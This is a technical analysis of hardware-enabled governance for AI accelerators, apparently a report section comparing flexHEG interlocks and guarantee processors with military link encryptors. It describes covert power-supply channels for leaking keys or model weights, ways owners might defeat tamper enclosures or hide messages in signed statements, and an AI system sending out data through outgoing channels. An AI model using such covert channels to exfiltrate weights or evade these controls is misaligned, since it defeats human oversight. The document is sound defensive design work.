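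A program can signal deliberately through the power supply by alternating between heavy arithmetic and idling. This can swing the current by hundreds of amps, which may be detectable by everything else on the same supply. The most powerful chips may therefore be the easiest to use for deliberate signalling, even though their accidental leaks are among the harder ones to read.

### Leaks that software creates

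Kuhn distinguishes between emissions from a system's normal operation and those from software written to produce them. TEMPEST limits were written for compromising emanations, which are unintentional by definition.

Kuhn used a single monitor to demonstrate the difference between what a viewer sees and what a radio receiver picks up. From a normal distance, people can't tell a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels from plain grey. A receiver picks up mainly the fine detail, so the checkerboard gives an eavesdropper the strongest signal a screen can produce, and plain grey gives the weakest. Kuhn's software varied the strength of a faint checkerboard across an ordinary picture. A viewer saw the picture, while a receiver 3 metres away recovered a paragraph of hidden text and a photograph after averaging 1,024 frames, or 12 to 17 seconds of signal.

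Kuhn also cut the same monitor's peak signal by 11.7 dB by smoothing the edges of letters, with little visible change to the text. An emission test run with ordinary text would have measured neither case. To certify that a chip is secure against its own owner, a laboratory would have to find the program that leaks the most out of all those anyone could run on it, which is much harder than measuring typical use.

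As Kuhn and Anderson (1998) point out in *Soft Tempest*, malicious code can also choose what to optimise: range, the cost of the receiver or the difficulty of noticing the signal. The cooperating sender can spread each bit over a long time as well. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel shows what this achieves:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the highest rate, in bits a second, at which data can get through reliably. B is the bandwidth in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. When the signal is far weaker than the noise, C is close to 1.44 × B × S/N. If B is 1 MHz and the signal is 50 dB below the noise, the sender can still send about 14 bits a second. Another 10 dB of isolation cuts this to 1.4, and another 10 dB to 0.14. Isolation slows the channel without ever closing it, so how much is enough depends on the size of the secret.

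### How long a key or a model takes to leak

The table compares a 256-bit key with a terabyte of model weights at four leakage rates. The first rate is an illustrative figure for a slow channel through a shared power supply. The other three are for indicator lights: the timing trick on a modem with lengthened flashes, the fastest error-free recovery, and the untested upper limit.

| Leak rate | 256-bit key | Terabyte of weights |
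| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 bits a second | 26 seconds | 25,000 years |
| 960 bits a second | 0.27 seconds | 260 years |
| 56,000 bits a second | 5 milliseconds | 4.5 years |
| 10 million bits a second | 26 microseconds | 9 days |

The rates differ by a factor of a million, and they depend on the equipment, the distance and the receiver. None was measured on a data-centre accelerator, so they can't be used to predict what one would leak. But the last two columns always differ by a factor of 31 billion, because a terabyte is that many times as large as the key. Any channel fast enough to threaten the weights would therefore expose the key almost immediately.

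Many chips leaking together could send the model out faster. If 10,000 accelerators each sent a different part of it at 10 bits a second, the terabyte would take two and a half years. The receiver would have to tell the chips' signals apart. Kuhn notes that an eavesdropper can do this with two identical computers side by side, because their clocks never run at exactly the same speed. Chips that share one power supply would also have to share its capacity to carry data, so the attacker would need many supplies or many receivers.

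Some secrets are much smaller than a model. A page of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits, which takes 40 minutes to leak at 10 bits a second. A developer's description of a new training method might fit on a few pages, so even slow channels are a danger to it.

A designer can aim for a maximum leakage rate to protect the weights, but that approach fails for a key that a hostile sender can read. To make 256 bits take ten years, the designer would have to hold the channel to less than a millionth of a bit a second. In the 1 MHz example, the signal would have to be about 122 dB below the noise, some 70 dB lower than for 10 bits a second. The designer would have to achieve this on every route out of the accelerator, including ones nobody has thought of, so it is far easier to keep the key where the accelerator can't read it.

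The key can then leak only by accident, through differential power analysis or a similar attack, and ordinary red/black engineering works well against this. Suppose an attacker needs 400 recordings to find the guarantee processor's signing key when its power supply is unprotected. A filter that weakens the signal by 60 dB makes it a thousand times smaller. Because averaging reduces noise only by the square root of the number of recordings, the attacker now needs a million times as many, or 400 million. Collecting them takes almost 13 years if the processor signs once a second, but less than five days if it signs a thousand times a second.

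The signing key is therefore the strongest candidate for its own chip, power supply and shielding, and the processor should also limit how often it uses the key. Any keys that encrypt the accelerator's traffic need the same treatment but are harder to protect because a busy link uses them constantly.

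## Design proposals: where a trusted/untrusted line could run on an AI accelerator

The flexHEG proposal already keeps the signing key on a separate guarantee processor. *Part II* of the flexHEG reports (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several ways of connecting that processor to an accelerator. The processor could plug into a spare PCIe slot, measure power draw from outside, or take over a component that servers already have. For more robust guarantees, the report proposes the interlock.

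### How the interlock works

Petrie and Aarne treat the accelerator as a black box, so nobody has to understand or trust its internal workings. The interlock is the only path by which data and instructions can enter or leave it. Suppose A and B are two accelerators training the same model, each in its own enclosure with its own interlock and guarantee processor. Data goes from A to B in these steps:

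1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which, using a unique ID for each.
2. A's guarantee processor looks up B's public key in a local table. In another version it asks an outside authority, which can also limit how much data A may send.
3. A's guarantee processor generates a random session key, loads it into the encryption engine on A's output, and sends B a copy that only B's guarantee processor can decrypt.
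4. B's guarantee processor recovers the session key and loads it into the engine on B's input. It can also check that A is an approved source.
5. A puts its results in a buffer in the interlock, where the guarantee processor can inspect them. The engine encrypts them and sends them out of the enclosure.
6. B's engine decrypts the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and passes it to B.

The proposed cipher, AES-GCM, combines data with a key stream by exclusive-or, as the teleprinter did with its paper tape. The stream depends only on the session key and a number that must never repeat, so the engine can compute it before the data arrives, and encryption adds almost no delay. Repeating the number encrypts two messages with the same stream, like using a tape twice. Their ciphertexts then satisfy c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the plaintexts, so an interceptor can cancel the stream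 without knowing it.

Accelerators often send the same data to many others, so each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. Anyone who breaks into a recipient can then read everything the sender encrypts with that key and forge messages from the sender. To expose forgeries, the sender could occasionally sign a summary of its past traffic with a private key that the recipients don't have.

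The interlock can also count computation. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the two have done only 3,000. Each interlock therefore keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator and attaches it to each message. The recipient keeps the higher figure for each entry, so A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. For a million accelerators, the log would take about 30 megabytes.

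The count is correct only if the interlocks handle all the data. If B received A's result over an unmonitored cable, B's log would show 1,000 operations instead of 3,000. An owner could also save a half-trained model and bring it back later as "training data", which would restart the count. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data, or the interlock could accept only data at least a few months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ through ten restarts would take at least 30 months.

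### Four places to put it

An interlock could be part of the accelerator die (the piece of silicon itself), a chiplet (a small separate die) beside it, part of the high-bandwidth memory, or a relay on the network. Petrie and Aarne don't list the traffic that would bypass an interlock in each location, so the table's entries for it are inferences from how current servers are wired.

| Location | Traffic it could cover | Traffic that could bypass it |
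| --- | --- | --- |
| On the die | Everything crossing the edge of the chip, including memory traffic if the designer routes it through | Data moving between the chip's own computing units |
| Chiplet | NVLink and PCIe, if both run through it | Memory traffic and any link that connects straight to the die |
| In the memory | Everything the accelerator stores or reads there | Data that enters and leaves through a link without being stored in that memory |
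| Network card | Traffic to other racks | NVLink, memory traffic and the data centre's other networks |

An interlock in the network card would be the easiest of these to add, but more traffic would bypass it than any of the others. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 accelerators through nine NVLink switches, while its back-end network cards carry data to other racks. A separate front-end network reaches the internet and stored copies of the model, and a third network lets staff monitor the hardware. When all of an H100's links run at full speed, an interlock in the network card would handle at most about an eighth of the traffic leaving the chip.

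A network card can fill part of this gap by reading the accelerator's memory directly. But the reads pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might forge them.

The enclosure could also surround the whole rack, so that the NVLink cables stay inside and only the cables leaving the rack need interlocks, including those for the front-end and management networks. This would make maintenance harder. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, with hardware faults behind 78% of the unexpected ones. If about 300 were hardware faults, a sealed 72-accelerator rack with the same failure rate would have one roughly every 40 days. Spare accelerators inside the rack would help, but they work better in a rack with central switches than in the grid layout of Google's chips, where one failed device disrupts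 the routes through its neighbours.

Some network switches add up data from many accelerators as it passes through. They can't do that with encrypted data, so each of these switches would be on the red side and would need its own guarantee processor and enclosure.

The location also affects how soon anyone could use the system. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add a controller to all the leading accelerators, and that newer chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. They think a retrofit could be ready in two to four years if it proves straightforward. Amazon already uses network cards of its own design, called Nitro, to keep its cloud customers' virtual machines apart.

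In *Interim Report*, an earlier version of the proposal, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) preferred a separate controller chip because outsiders could audit it more easily than a circuit inside a closed design. They said its main weakness was that someone could intercept accelerators before the manufacturer attached the controller. One remedy is to pair the two chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator won't run without its own controller.

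### The encryptor and the controller compared

Petrie and Aarne's technical report on flexHEG, Dalrymple's 2025 talk on the idea, and the main text of the 2024 and 2025 overviews don't mention red/black separation, TEMPEST or link encryptors. They draw instead on confidential computing, tamper-resistant cryptographic modules and data diodes. Still, the parts of a flexHEG design correspond fairly closely to those of a link encryptor.

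| | Link encryptor | FlexHEG interlock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red side | Keyboard or host computer, and the key circuits | Accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor |
| Black side | The communications line | Cables, switches and everything else outside the enclosure |
| Cipher | Often a secret design, such as SAVILLE | AES-GCM, a public standard |
| Bypass | Addresses and control signals | Addresses, rule updates and signed statements |
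| Keys | Loaded by the operator | Session keys that the guarantee processor generates, plus its own signing key |
| Operator | Owns the secrets and wants to protect them | Owns the model but may want to escape the rules |
| Attacker | An outsider listening on the black side | An outsider, the owner, or a state that helped design the controller |

The signed statement is a new kind of bypass, because it is meant to tell outsiders something about the red side. A statement that a training run stayed under an agreed limit reveals one bit, but the exact count, which Petrie and Aarne store in 12 bytes, could reveal up to 96 bits. An owner who controlled the last digits of the count could hide a message in them. The same problem arises with the packet headers that pass through Rushby's censor.

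In the 2024 proposal, Petrie and colleagues ruled out "phoning home" without the owner's permission and review. This protects the owner from a controller that reports too much, but leaves the inspector exposed to an owner who chooses when to release a statement. That is one reason to fix the format and timing of statements in advance.

### Why the controller needs two lines

An encryptor has one main boundary, between red and black. The controller needs that boundary and another one inside the red area:

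```
Accelerator  <--|-->  Controller  <--||-->  Network
                |                    ||
            trust line         red/black line
```

The *red/black line* separates readable data inside the enclosure from encrypted data outside. It is meant to stop outsiders from reading the model or altering it in transit, so the model can cross it only through the cipher. The *trust line* separates the controller from an accelerator that may be running hostile software. Readable data has to cross this line in both directions, so encryption can't secure it. The design must instead prevent the accelerator from changing the rules, reading the keys or sending anything around the controller.

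Either line can fail while the other holds. If a session key leaks onto the network, an outsider can read the model, but the operation count is still correct. If the accelerator overwrites the count, outsiders still see only encrypted data, but the controller signs a false statement. An inspector who tested only the encryption would miss the second failure.

The censor in Rushby's encryptor was an early form of the trust line, but it guarded only the bypass, while the controller has to guard everything the accelerator can reach. The guarantee processor may also read the accelerator's memory, but the accelerator must not be able to read the guarantee processor's.

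Reading the memory doesn't show whether the accelerator did the reported work. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of the calculations. They suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it could recheck about one result in 192. If the accelerator returned 1,000 false results, the chance that none would be rechecked is (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that the accelerator can't predict which results will be checked and that the guarantee processor receives the real inputs and outputs.

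The trust line also needs an electrical barrier, but the designs include little detail on one. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in the design could plant a weakness in the electrical coupling between components, but they specify no separate power supplies, grounds or internal shielding for the guarantee processor. The KG-84 had separate red and black power supplies even though its red side was trusted. In a flexHEG, a hostile program could use circuits on the accelerator to measure small voltage changes while the adjacent guarantee processor signs a statement.

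One of Petrie and Aarne's suggestions conflicts with red/black practice. To discourage tampering, they propose placing the guarantee processor close to fragile parts such as tamper sensors or the interconnect, so that an attacker who drills towards it is likely to break something. But the interconnect carries the lines that leave the enclosure, and NSTISSC's rules kept red processors away from such lines. A designer could still place the processor near the interconnect, but would have to make up for the short distance with shielding or optical isolation.

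### Who relies on the device for what

In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, sets out its requirements in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The table summarises what Dalrymple expects each party to be able to rely on.

| Property | Who relies on the device | Possible adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality of the owner's data | Owner | The governing authority and outsiders |
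| Integrity of the owner's data | Owner | The governing authority and outsiders |
| Limits on which computations can run | Governing authority | The owner, perhaps with secret help from a foreign government |
| Freedom from any other restriction | Owner | An authority acting outside its published policies |

Two parties who don't trust each other could accept one device under this division, because the authority can block forbidden computations while the owner keeps its computations secret. Dalrymple wants the owner's protection to survive any future firmware update, so that the authority couldn't later use the device for surveillance. A designer would probably have to build that protection into the hardware, since an update could remove a protection that existed only in software.

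The requirement to work behind a data diode serves the same purpose. In Dalrymple's design, rules can enter the device but nothing has to leave. He suggests authenticated rule updates as often as every ten minutes, which a transmitter could broadcast to every device. Satellites could also broadcast signed signals that let a chip check its own location without reporting it. He wants devices to work without an outgoing channel for security as well as privacy, because a high-risk AI system might use any such channel to send out data.

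A diode in this direction suits enforcement better than verification. A controller can block forbidden work without sending any messages, but to prove what its owner did, it must send out a signed statement. Staff could review the statement and carry it out by hand, but this would be slower. The diode also prevents the device from reporting that it missed an update. If the rules make it stop when updates are overdue, a broken or jammed transmitter could shut down a whole data centre.

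Dalrymple would also surround the device with sources of ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to hide its emissions. He argues that engineers should be able to list and block every way information could escape, because any physical volume has an enclosing surface and signals weaken with distance.

NSA's engineers kept finding TEMPEST leakage routes they hadn't listed, which is a reason for doubt. Noise around the enclosure also wouldn't hide signals on the power cable, which would still need filters. Noise only slows a leak if a program is signaling deliberately, so it protects the signing key better than it protects a short secret that the accelerator itself holds.

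### When the owner wants the separation to fail

A soldier operating an encryptor gains nothing by defeating it, since his own messages would leak. A chip's owner also benefits from the red/black line, which protects a valuable model from thieves, but may want to break the trust line to train a larger model than an agreement allows. The owner has the hardware, can spend years studying it, and can sacrifice some chips to learn how to open the rest.

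A flexHEG therefore depends on its secure enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne describe two main kinds. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit and the owner wants to avoid being caught. A *tamper-responsive* enclosure responds as soon as it detects tampering, which is necessary if the owner is willing to break an agreement openly.

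A tamper-responsive enclosure might have a fine conductor winding through its walls. Drilling through a wall changes the conductor's resistance or capacitance, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If the device detects a breach, it could erase its keys, as a KG-84 does when someone throws its switch. Erasing the keys prevents false statements but may leave a usable accelerator, so the response could also disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider doing this with charged capacitors that overload the chip, microscopic connections that a high voltage closes permanently, or a reactive material that burns the silicon.

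Another option is to derive the key from the enclosure itself. Small random differences in a conductive mesh give each enclosure unique electrical properties, which the device measures to reconstruct its key. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements and destroys the key, even without a battery. But reconstruction may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining this approach with sensors that react in milliseconds.

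A false alarm is more serious here than in an encryptor, because military users can load new keys and carry on, while an owner whose accelerator destroys itself loses an expensive chip. The response mechanism is also a tempting target for sabotage. Petrie and colleagues want it completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The strength of these enclosures is uncertain. According to Petrie and Aarne, only four products on sale in early 2025 had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. Researchers had broken an older IBM module. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but nobody outside government can say what that would cost per device.

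The effort needed to open an enclosure determines which threats it can protect against. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to open only one enclosure, while an owner who wants to escape a limit on large training runs may have to open thousands without ruining the chips. An attack that takes a skilled team a week per enclosure would be practical for the thief but impractical for the owner, unless the team extracted something it could reuse on every chip, such as a shared key.

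The enclosure doesn't protect against a controller that was compromised from the start. The flexHEG reports propose an open design to address this. Any party could study the published plans, then pick chips at random and scan them to check that they match. FPGAs could make this easier because their structure is regular and their configuration can be public.

Openness helps most with finding circuits that shouldn't be there. It helps less with an electrical weakness caused by the spacing of two correct circuits, which a reviewer would have to measure or simulate. Openness is also uncommon in physical security. Makers of tamper-resistant modules publish little about their defences, which Petrie and Aarne attribute to the field's reliance on obscurity. An enclosure with a published design would have to withstand attackers who had read it.

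The third part of the reply is to give the same instructions to several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and compare their results. Suppose there are three, and each manufacturer has an independent 10% chance of having planted a harmful fault. If the device required all three to agree, a single bad processor could stop the accelerator, and the chance of having at least one would be 27%. If the device followed the majority, at least two processors would have to be bad, and the chance of that is 2.8%. Bauer and colleagues recommended building duplicate access maps differently for the same reason. The percentages don't hold if one government controls two of the manufacturers, and some researchers doubt that rival states could ever trust the same chip.

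### Related hardware that already exists

Parts of the trust line have a precedent in chip designs that treat third-party components as untrusted. *A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration* (Pauls, Haas and Verma) describes one such design from the Barkhausen Institut, a research institute in Dresden. The chip is divided into tiles, each with its own *trusted communication unit*. The hardware in these units prevents two tiles from communicating until a small operating system, running on its own tile, sets up a channel between them.

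To add an AI core from another company, the designers wrap it in a tile with a simple processor and some memory. The core can reach only designated parts of that memory, and any data going beyond it must pass through the communication unit. In their example, a home voice assistant uses one core to turn speech into text and another to work out what the user wants, and the second core never receives the recording.

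The unit takes up 7.7% of the tile that holds the AI core, which supports the claim that a small controller can supervise a component nobody can inspect. The figure comes from a completed chip layout in a 22-nanometre process, and the paper reports no measurements from a manufactured chip. The AI core also performs only 32 billion operations a second, about 1/62,000 of Petrie and Aarne's figure for an H100.

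The threat also differs, because Pauls and colleagues protect a device's owner from a component inside it, whereas a flexHEG has to withstand the owner. Like an access map, the communication unit controls where data goes but doesn't interpret it. The tiles also share one piece of silicon, so the units alone wouldn't stop signals from passing through a shared power supply.

Confidential computing is much closer to everyday use in data centres. It runs a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the machine's other software can't read or alter. The hardware can also provide *attestation*, a signed report of which software it loaded. A cloud customer can check this report before sending a secret model, and so doesn't have to trust the cloud company's operating system.

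Nvidia's H100 brought confidential computing to large accelerators, encrypting the data the chip exchanges with the host processor over PCIe. In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's early-access version worked only within a single server. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation, Blackwell, might also encrypt NVLink. Multi-server support and NVLink encryption both matter for the red/black line, because a large training run spans many servers and sends much of its data over NVLink.

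In *SoK*, presented at a conference in February 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs for trusted execution on accelerators and concluded that such designs had yet to reach wide use. Of the 51, 43 worked with only one kind of accelerator and 42 relied on protections in the host's main processor. Only 12 had published their source code, so most would fail the flexHEG requirement for an open design. The survey also found that many designs leave the accelerator's memory unencrypted and can't withstand physical attacks.

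Some designs rely on the main processor's software for security, some put the controls on the accelerator's side, and others combine the two. A few of the accelerator-side designs, including HETEE (2020), put a separate security controller between the host and the accelerator, similar to an interlock. The H100's controls are inside the accelerator, so the customer has to trust Nvidia's chip, the component that the interlock was meant to treat as a black box.

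Confidential computing also leaves the choice of software to the owner. Attestation makes it harder to lie about which program ran, but an owner who wants to break a rule can run a different program and not request an attestation report. An inspector would then have to notice that the report was missing and find another way to account for the chip's time. An interlock configured to enforce rules would instead block the data.

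## Engineering estimates: separation at accelerator power and bandwidth

An interlock has to encrypt data as fast as the accelerator's links carry it, and a power supply can hide changes in the accelerator's load only if it can store enough energy. Rough estimates suggest that encrypting the traffic is feasible, but that hiding changes in the load is much harder, especially when they are slow.

### The cost of encrypting the traffic

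Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost from the structure of the cipher. AES-256 processes its data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations a byte. Authentication adds half as much again, for a total of about 75. They compare this with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second that an H100 can perform on 8-bit integers. For NVLink:

900 × 10⁹ bytes/s × 75 operations/byte ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations/s = 3.4%

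The table repeats the calculation for Rubin, the current generation, using NVIDIA's listed rate of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit floating-point operations per second.

| Traffic | H100 | Share of its operations | Rubin | Share of its operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% | 19,200 GB/s | 8.2% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% | 3,000 GB/s | 1.3% |
| PCIe (H100) or network cards (Rubin) | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 450 GB/s | 0.2% |

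Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory figure of 3,000, but their answer of 0.5% is correct for the PCIe figure of 128. The shares are smaller for Rubin because its arithmetic is about nine times faster than the H100's, while its NVLink is only 3.3 times faster.

These percentages are estimates, and they depend heavily on which operations one counts. An accelerator reaches its highest rates in circuits that only multiply matrices, whereas AES substitutes bytes and combines them by exclusive-or. The H100's general-purpose circuits perform about 67 × 10¹² operations a second, by NVIDIA's figures for 32-bit arithmetic. Encrypting all of its NVLink traffic would take 67.5 × 10¹², which would leave no general-purpose capacity for other work. If one counts 8-bit integer operations for Rubin, as for the H100, NVLink encryption would use 90% of them. Wccftech's *NVIDIA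 Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists only 0.25 × 10¹⁵ of these operations a second.

Dedicated cipher circuits avoid this problem. A general-purpose processor fetches an instruction and moves data around for every operation, while a dedicated circuit can lay out the 14 rounds in a row, with each round processing a different block at the same time. Once all the rounds are busy, the circuit outputs a 16-byte block every clock tick, or 16 gigabytes a second at 1 GHz. AES-GCM encrypts each block separately, so the circuits can work in parallel. 57 of them could handle an H100's NVLink traffic, and 188 could handle Rubin's.

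Network cards already encrypt 100 gigabytes a second this way. According to NVIDIA, Rubin systems can also encrypt NVLink, PCIe and the link to the host processor "without sacrificing throughput or latency". Elsewhere, the company more cautiously calls the performance "near-native". NVIDIA's list of encrypted links doesn't include the accelerator's own memory, the most demanding row in the table. Memory traffic needs encryption only if the memory is outside the secure enclosure, which is a good reason to put it inside.

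The accelerator could also run the encryption in its own software, but Petrie and Aarne note that this would require finding a safe way to deliver the keys. This seems unworkable against a hostile owner, whose programs could read the key. For an interlock too slow to encrypt all traffic, they suggest authenticating a random sample instead. That could expose forged data with much less processing, but it would leave the unencrypted traffic readable.

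### Clean power for the controller

The TACLANE-FLEX encryptor typically draws 32 watts, according to its manufacturer. A B200 accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts Rubin's rating at 2,300 watts. At these figures, the accelerators use 38 to 72 times as much power as the encryptor.

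The encryptor carries only 1 gigabit a second in each direction, so encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic at the same power per bit would take 3,600 encryptors and 115 kilowatts. This is a poor guide to the power a cipher circuit would need, because most of the encryptor's 32 watts presumably goes to other parts, such as network ports and processors. Petrie and Aarne's 3.4% is more useful, and comes to 24 of an H100's 700 watts. The guarantee processor, at 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, would add about 6 watts at equal efficiency. A controller drawing around 30 watts is therefore plausible, though this is an estimate for a device nobody has built.

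The controller needs a supply that the accelerator can neither disturb nor observe. Suppose both run from a 48-volt rail with a thousandth of an ohm of shared resistance. If the accelerator's load jumps by 500 watts, the current rises by about 10 amps and the rail drops by 10 millivolts. If the controller draws an extra tenth of a watt while signing a statement, the rail drops by only 2 microvolts. A hostile program would struggle to detect that drop in one attempt, but it could average over many attempts.

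A sudden drop in voltage can also be an attack. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker can disturb a chip's power supply while the chip checks its software's signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. A common defence is to repeat the check several times and compare the results. An isolated supply with some stored energy would also help, since it could power the controller through the disturbance.

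A shunt regulator would suit this job because its draw is constant. At 20% regulator efficiency, a 30-watt controller would draw 150 watts, which is wasteful but possible, while a 1,200-watt accelerator would draw 6,000 watts.

Another option is to disconnect the controller from the power supply while it signs. If a signature takes 10 milliseconds at 30 watts, the controller needs 0.3 joules, which a small bank of capacitors can hold. The circuit would have to drain the capacitors to a fixed voltage before reconnecting them. Otherwise the recharging current would show how much energy the signature had used.

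### Hiding the accelerator's load

Training makes accelerators' power draw rise and fall sharply in a regular cycle, because accelerators working on the same model compute together, then pause together to exchange results. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, report that an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it stops to communicate. They estimate that a job on 50,000 accelerators might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) reports accelerator measurements with a cycle of about 20 seconds (0.05 Hz), which it attributes to training iterations. Anyone who can monitor the power supply could therefore count the steps of a training run without decrypting anything.

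To hide these changes, the outside supply has to stay steady while a local store covers the difference. If the accelerator draws 500 watts more than the supply delivers for 10 milliseconds, the store must provide 500 × 0.01 = 5 joules. A capacitor of C farads whose voltage falls from V₁ to V₂ releases

E = ½C(V₁² − V₂²)

On a 48-volt rail that may fall to 43 volts, each farad of capacitance releases 227.5 joules, so supplying 5 joules takes 22 millifarads, or a handful of large capacitors. A swing lasting one second needs 100 times as much energy, 500 joules, which takes 2.2 farads.

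Manufacturers have begun to build such stores into their power shelves, the units that supply a rack, to protect the electricity grid from sudden changes. The GB300 shelf holds 65 joules per accelerator, according to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, and capacitors take up about half the volume of its power supplies. NVIDIA claims about six times as much for the Rubin rack.

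| | Energy per accelerator | Time at 500 W | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed for a brief swing | 5 J | 10 ms | Calculated |
| GB300 shelf (2025) | 65 J | 0.13 s | Manufacturer's specification |
| Rubin rack (2026) | about 390 J | 0.8 s | Calculated from the manufacturer's "6x" |
| Needed for a one-second swing | 500 J | 1 s | Calculated |
| Needed for half a 20-second cycle | 5,000 J | 10 s | Calculated |

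The times assume that all the stored energy is usable. Real swings can also exceed 500 watts. An 80% drop from 1,200 watts is 960 watts, which would use up the GB300's stored energy in 68 milliseconds. Jensen and colleagues similarly say that the GB300's capacitors handle changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds.

Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes a 110-kilowatt shelf with six supplies and a buffer of more than 1,200 joules. The datasheet doesn't state explicitly whether that figure is for each supply or the whole shelf. Each supply seems more likely, because the datasheet also lists a runtime of over 20 milliseconds without input at full load, which takes at least 2,200 joules. At 1,200 joules per supply, four such shelves would hold about 400 joules for each of the rack's 72 accelerators, close to the figure in the table.

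These products hide the fast part of the signal but leave the slow part visible. In a test on a GB200 rack training a language model, NVIDIA measured a 30% cut in the peak power drawn from the grid. That helps the operator, but it falls far short of the 100 dB of attenuation expected of a red/black power filter.

The position of the energy store also matters, because the GB300 shelf smooths only the power the rack draws from the grid. The wiring inside the rack still carries the full power swings, so neighbouring accelerators could signal to each other through it, much as FPGAs have received messages through a shared power supply in the laboratory. If each accelerator has its own secure enclosure, each enclosure needs its own store, and capacitors storing 390 joules would take up a lot of room.

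### Batteries, extra work and slow signals

Batteries hold far more energy than capacitors. The 5,000 joules for half a training cycle are only 1.4 watt-hours, about a tenth of what a phone battery holds. Wear is the greater problem because a 20-second cycle repeats about 1.6 million times a year. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) notes that the backup batteries in a typical data centre aren't intended for such repeated smoothing. Supercapacitors tolerate very frequent cycling, but *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) finds that they can't supply power for minutes. Several designs therefore combine batteries and supercapacitors.

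Jensen and colleagues put a passive filter and a battery between the rack and the rest of the building. The filter handles changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds and the battery handles the rest. They tested a 10-kilowatt prototype by replaying a recorded power trace, and its sudden drops became gradual changes over tens of seconds. Their rule for controlling the battery is

di_B/dt + βi_B + di_R/dt = 0

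where i_R is the current the rack uses, i_B is the current going into the battery, and β sets how quickly the outside draw may change. The supply provides i = i_R + i_B, so the rule is equivalent to di/dt = β(i_R − i). This is a low-pass filter: the outside draw is a delayed and smoothed copy of the real load.

If β is 0.1 per second, a variation that repeats every second reaches the outside at 1.6% of its original size, one that repeats every 20 seconds at 30%, and one that repeats every 100 seconds at 85%. The battery smooths the load for the grid, as Jensen and colleagues designed it to, but a program could still use power draw as a covert channel by varying it slowly. At one bit every 100 seconds, a 256-bit key takes about seven hours to send.

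The alternative is to keep the load constant by wasting power. NVIDIA's GB300 has a "power burner" mode that keeps an accelerator's power draw high when its work stops. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a software version, called gap filling, that runs extra calculations during the pauses. The cluster's operators initially budgeted 960 watts per accelerator. If an accelerator's draw would otherwise fall by 80% from that level during a pause, holding it at 960 watts would waste 768 watts.

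Gap filling would help an owner keep a training run private, but it can't stop the owner from leaking on purpose, because the owner controls it. A single software setting turns on the cluster's version, and a program could just as easily vary the extra work to carry a message. To close the channel, a trusted circuit outside the accelerator would have to measure the load and burn enough extra power to keep the total draw at the accelerator's maximum all the time. It would also need a capacitor store to cover the moment before it reacts.

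### Power readings as evidence

An inspector may want the load to stay visible. Petrie and Aarne list power use among the measurements a guarantee processor could check, because different kinds of work produce different power patterns. One flexHEG prototype already takes high-resolution power readings. Readings detailed enough to reveal a forbidden training run to an inspector would also reveal permitted runs to a spy.

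The sensor therefore has to sit on the accelerator's side of the energy store:

```
Outside supply --> Energy store --> Sensor --> Accelerator
                                      |
                                      v
                             Guarantee processor
```

A sensor in the position shown measures the unsmoothed load, so its readings are red data, whereas one to the left of the store would measure only the smoothed load. The red readings should go only to the guarantee processor, but current equipment doesn't work that way. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* notes that NVIDIA's management software reports each accelerator's power in real time, and Flex's shelf offers monitoring over a network connection. If these features were left on, someone could read the load from the management network however good the filters were.

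Moving the sensor inside also means the inspector has to trust it. An outside meter could partly check its readings, because an energy store delays energy without changing the total for long. An accelerator running at 1,200 watts uses 4.3 million joules an hour, and a 390-joule store can shift that reading by less than 0.01%. The inspector could compare the meter's hourly totals with the guarantee processor's signed figures without seeing individual training steps. Hourly readings would still show roughly when the chips were busy, so the two sides might agree on daily totals instead.

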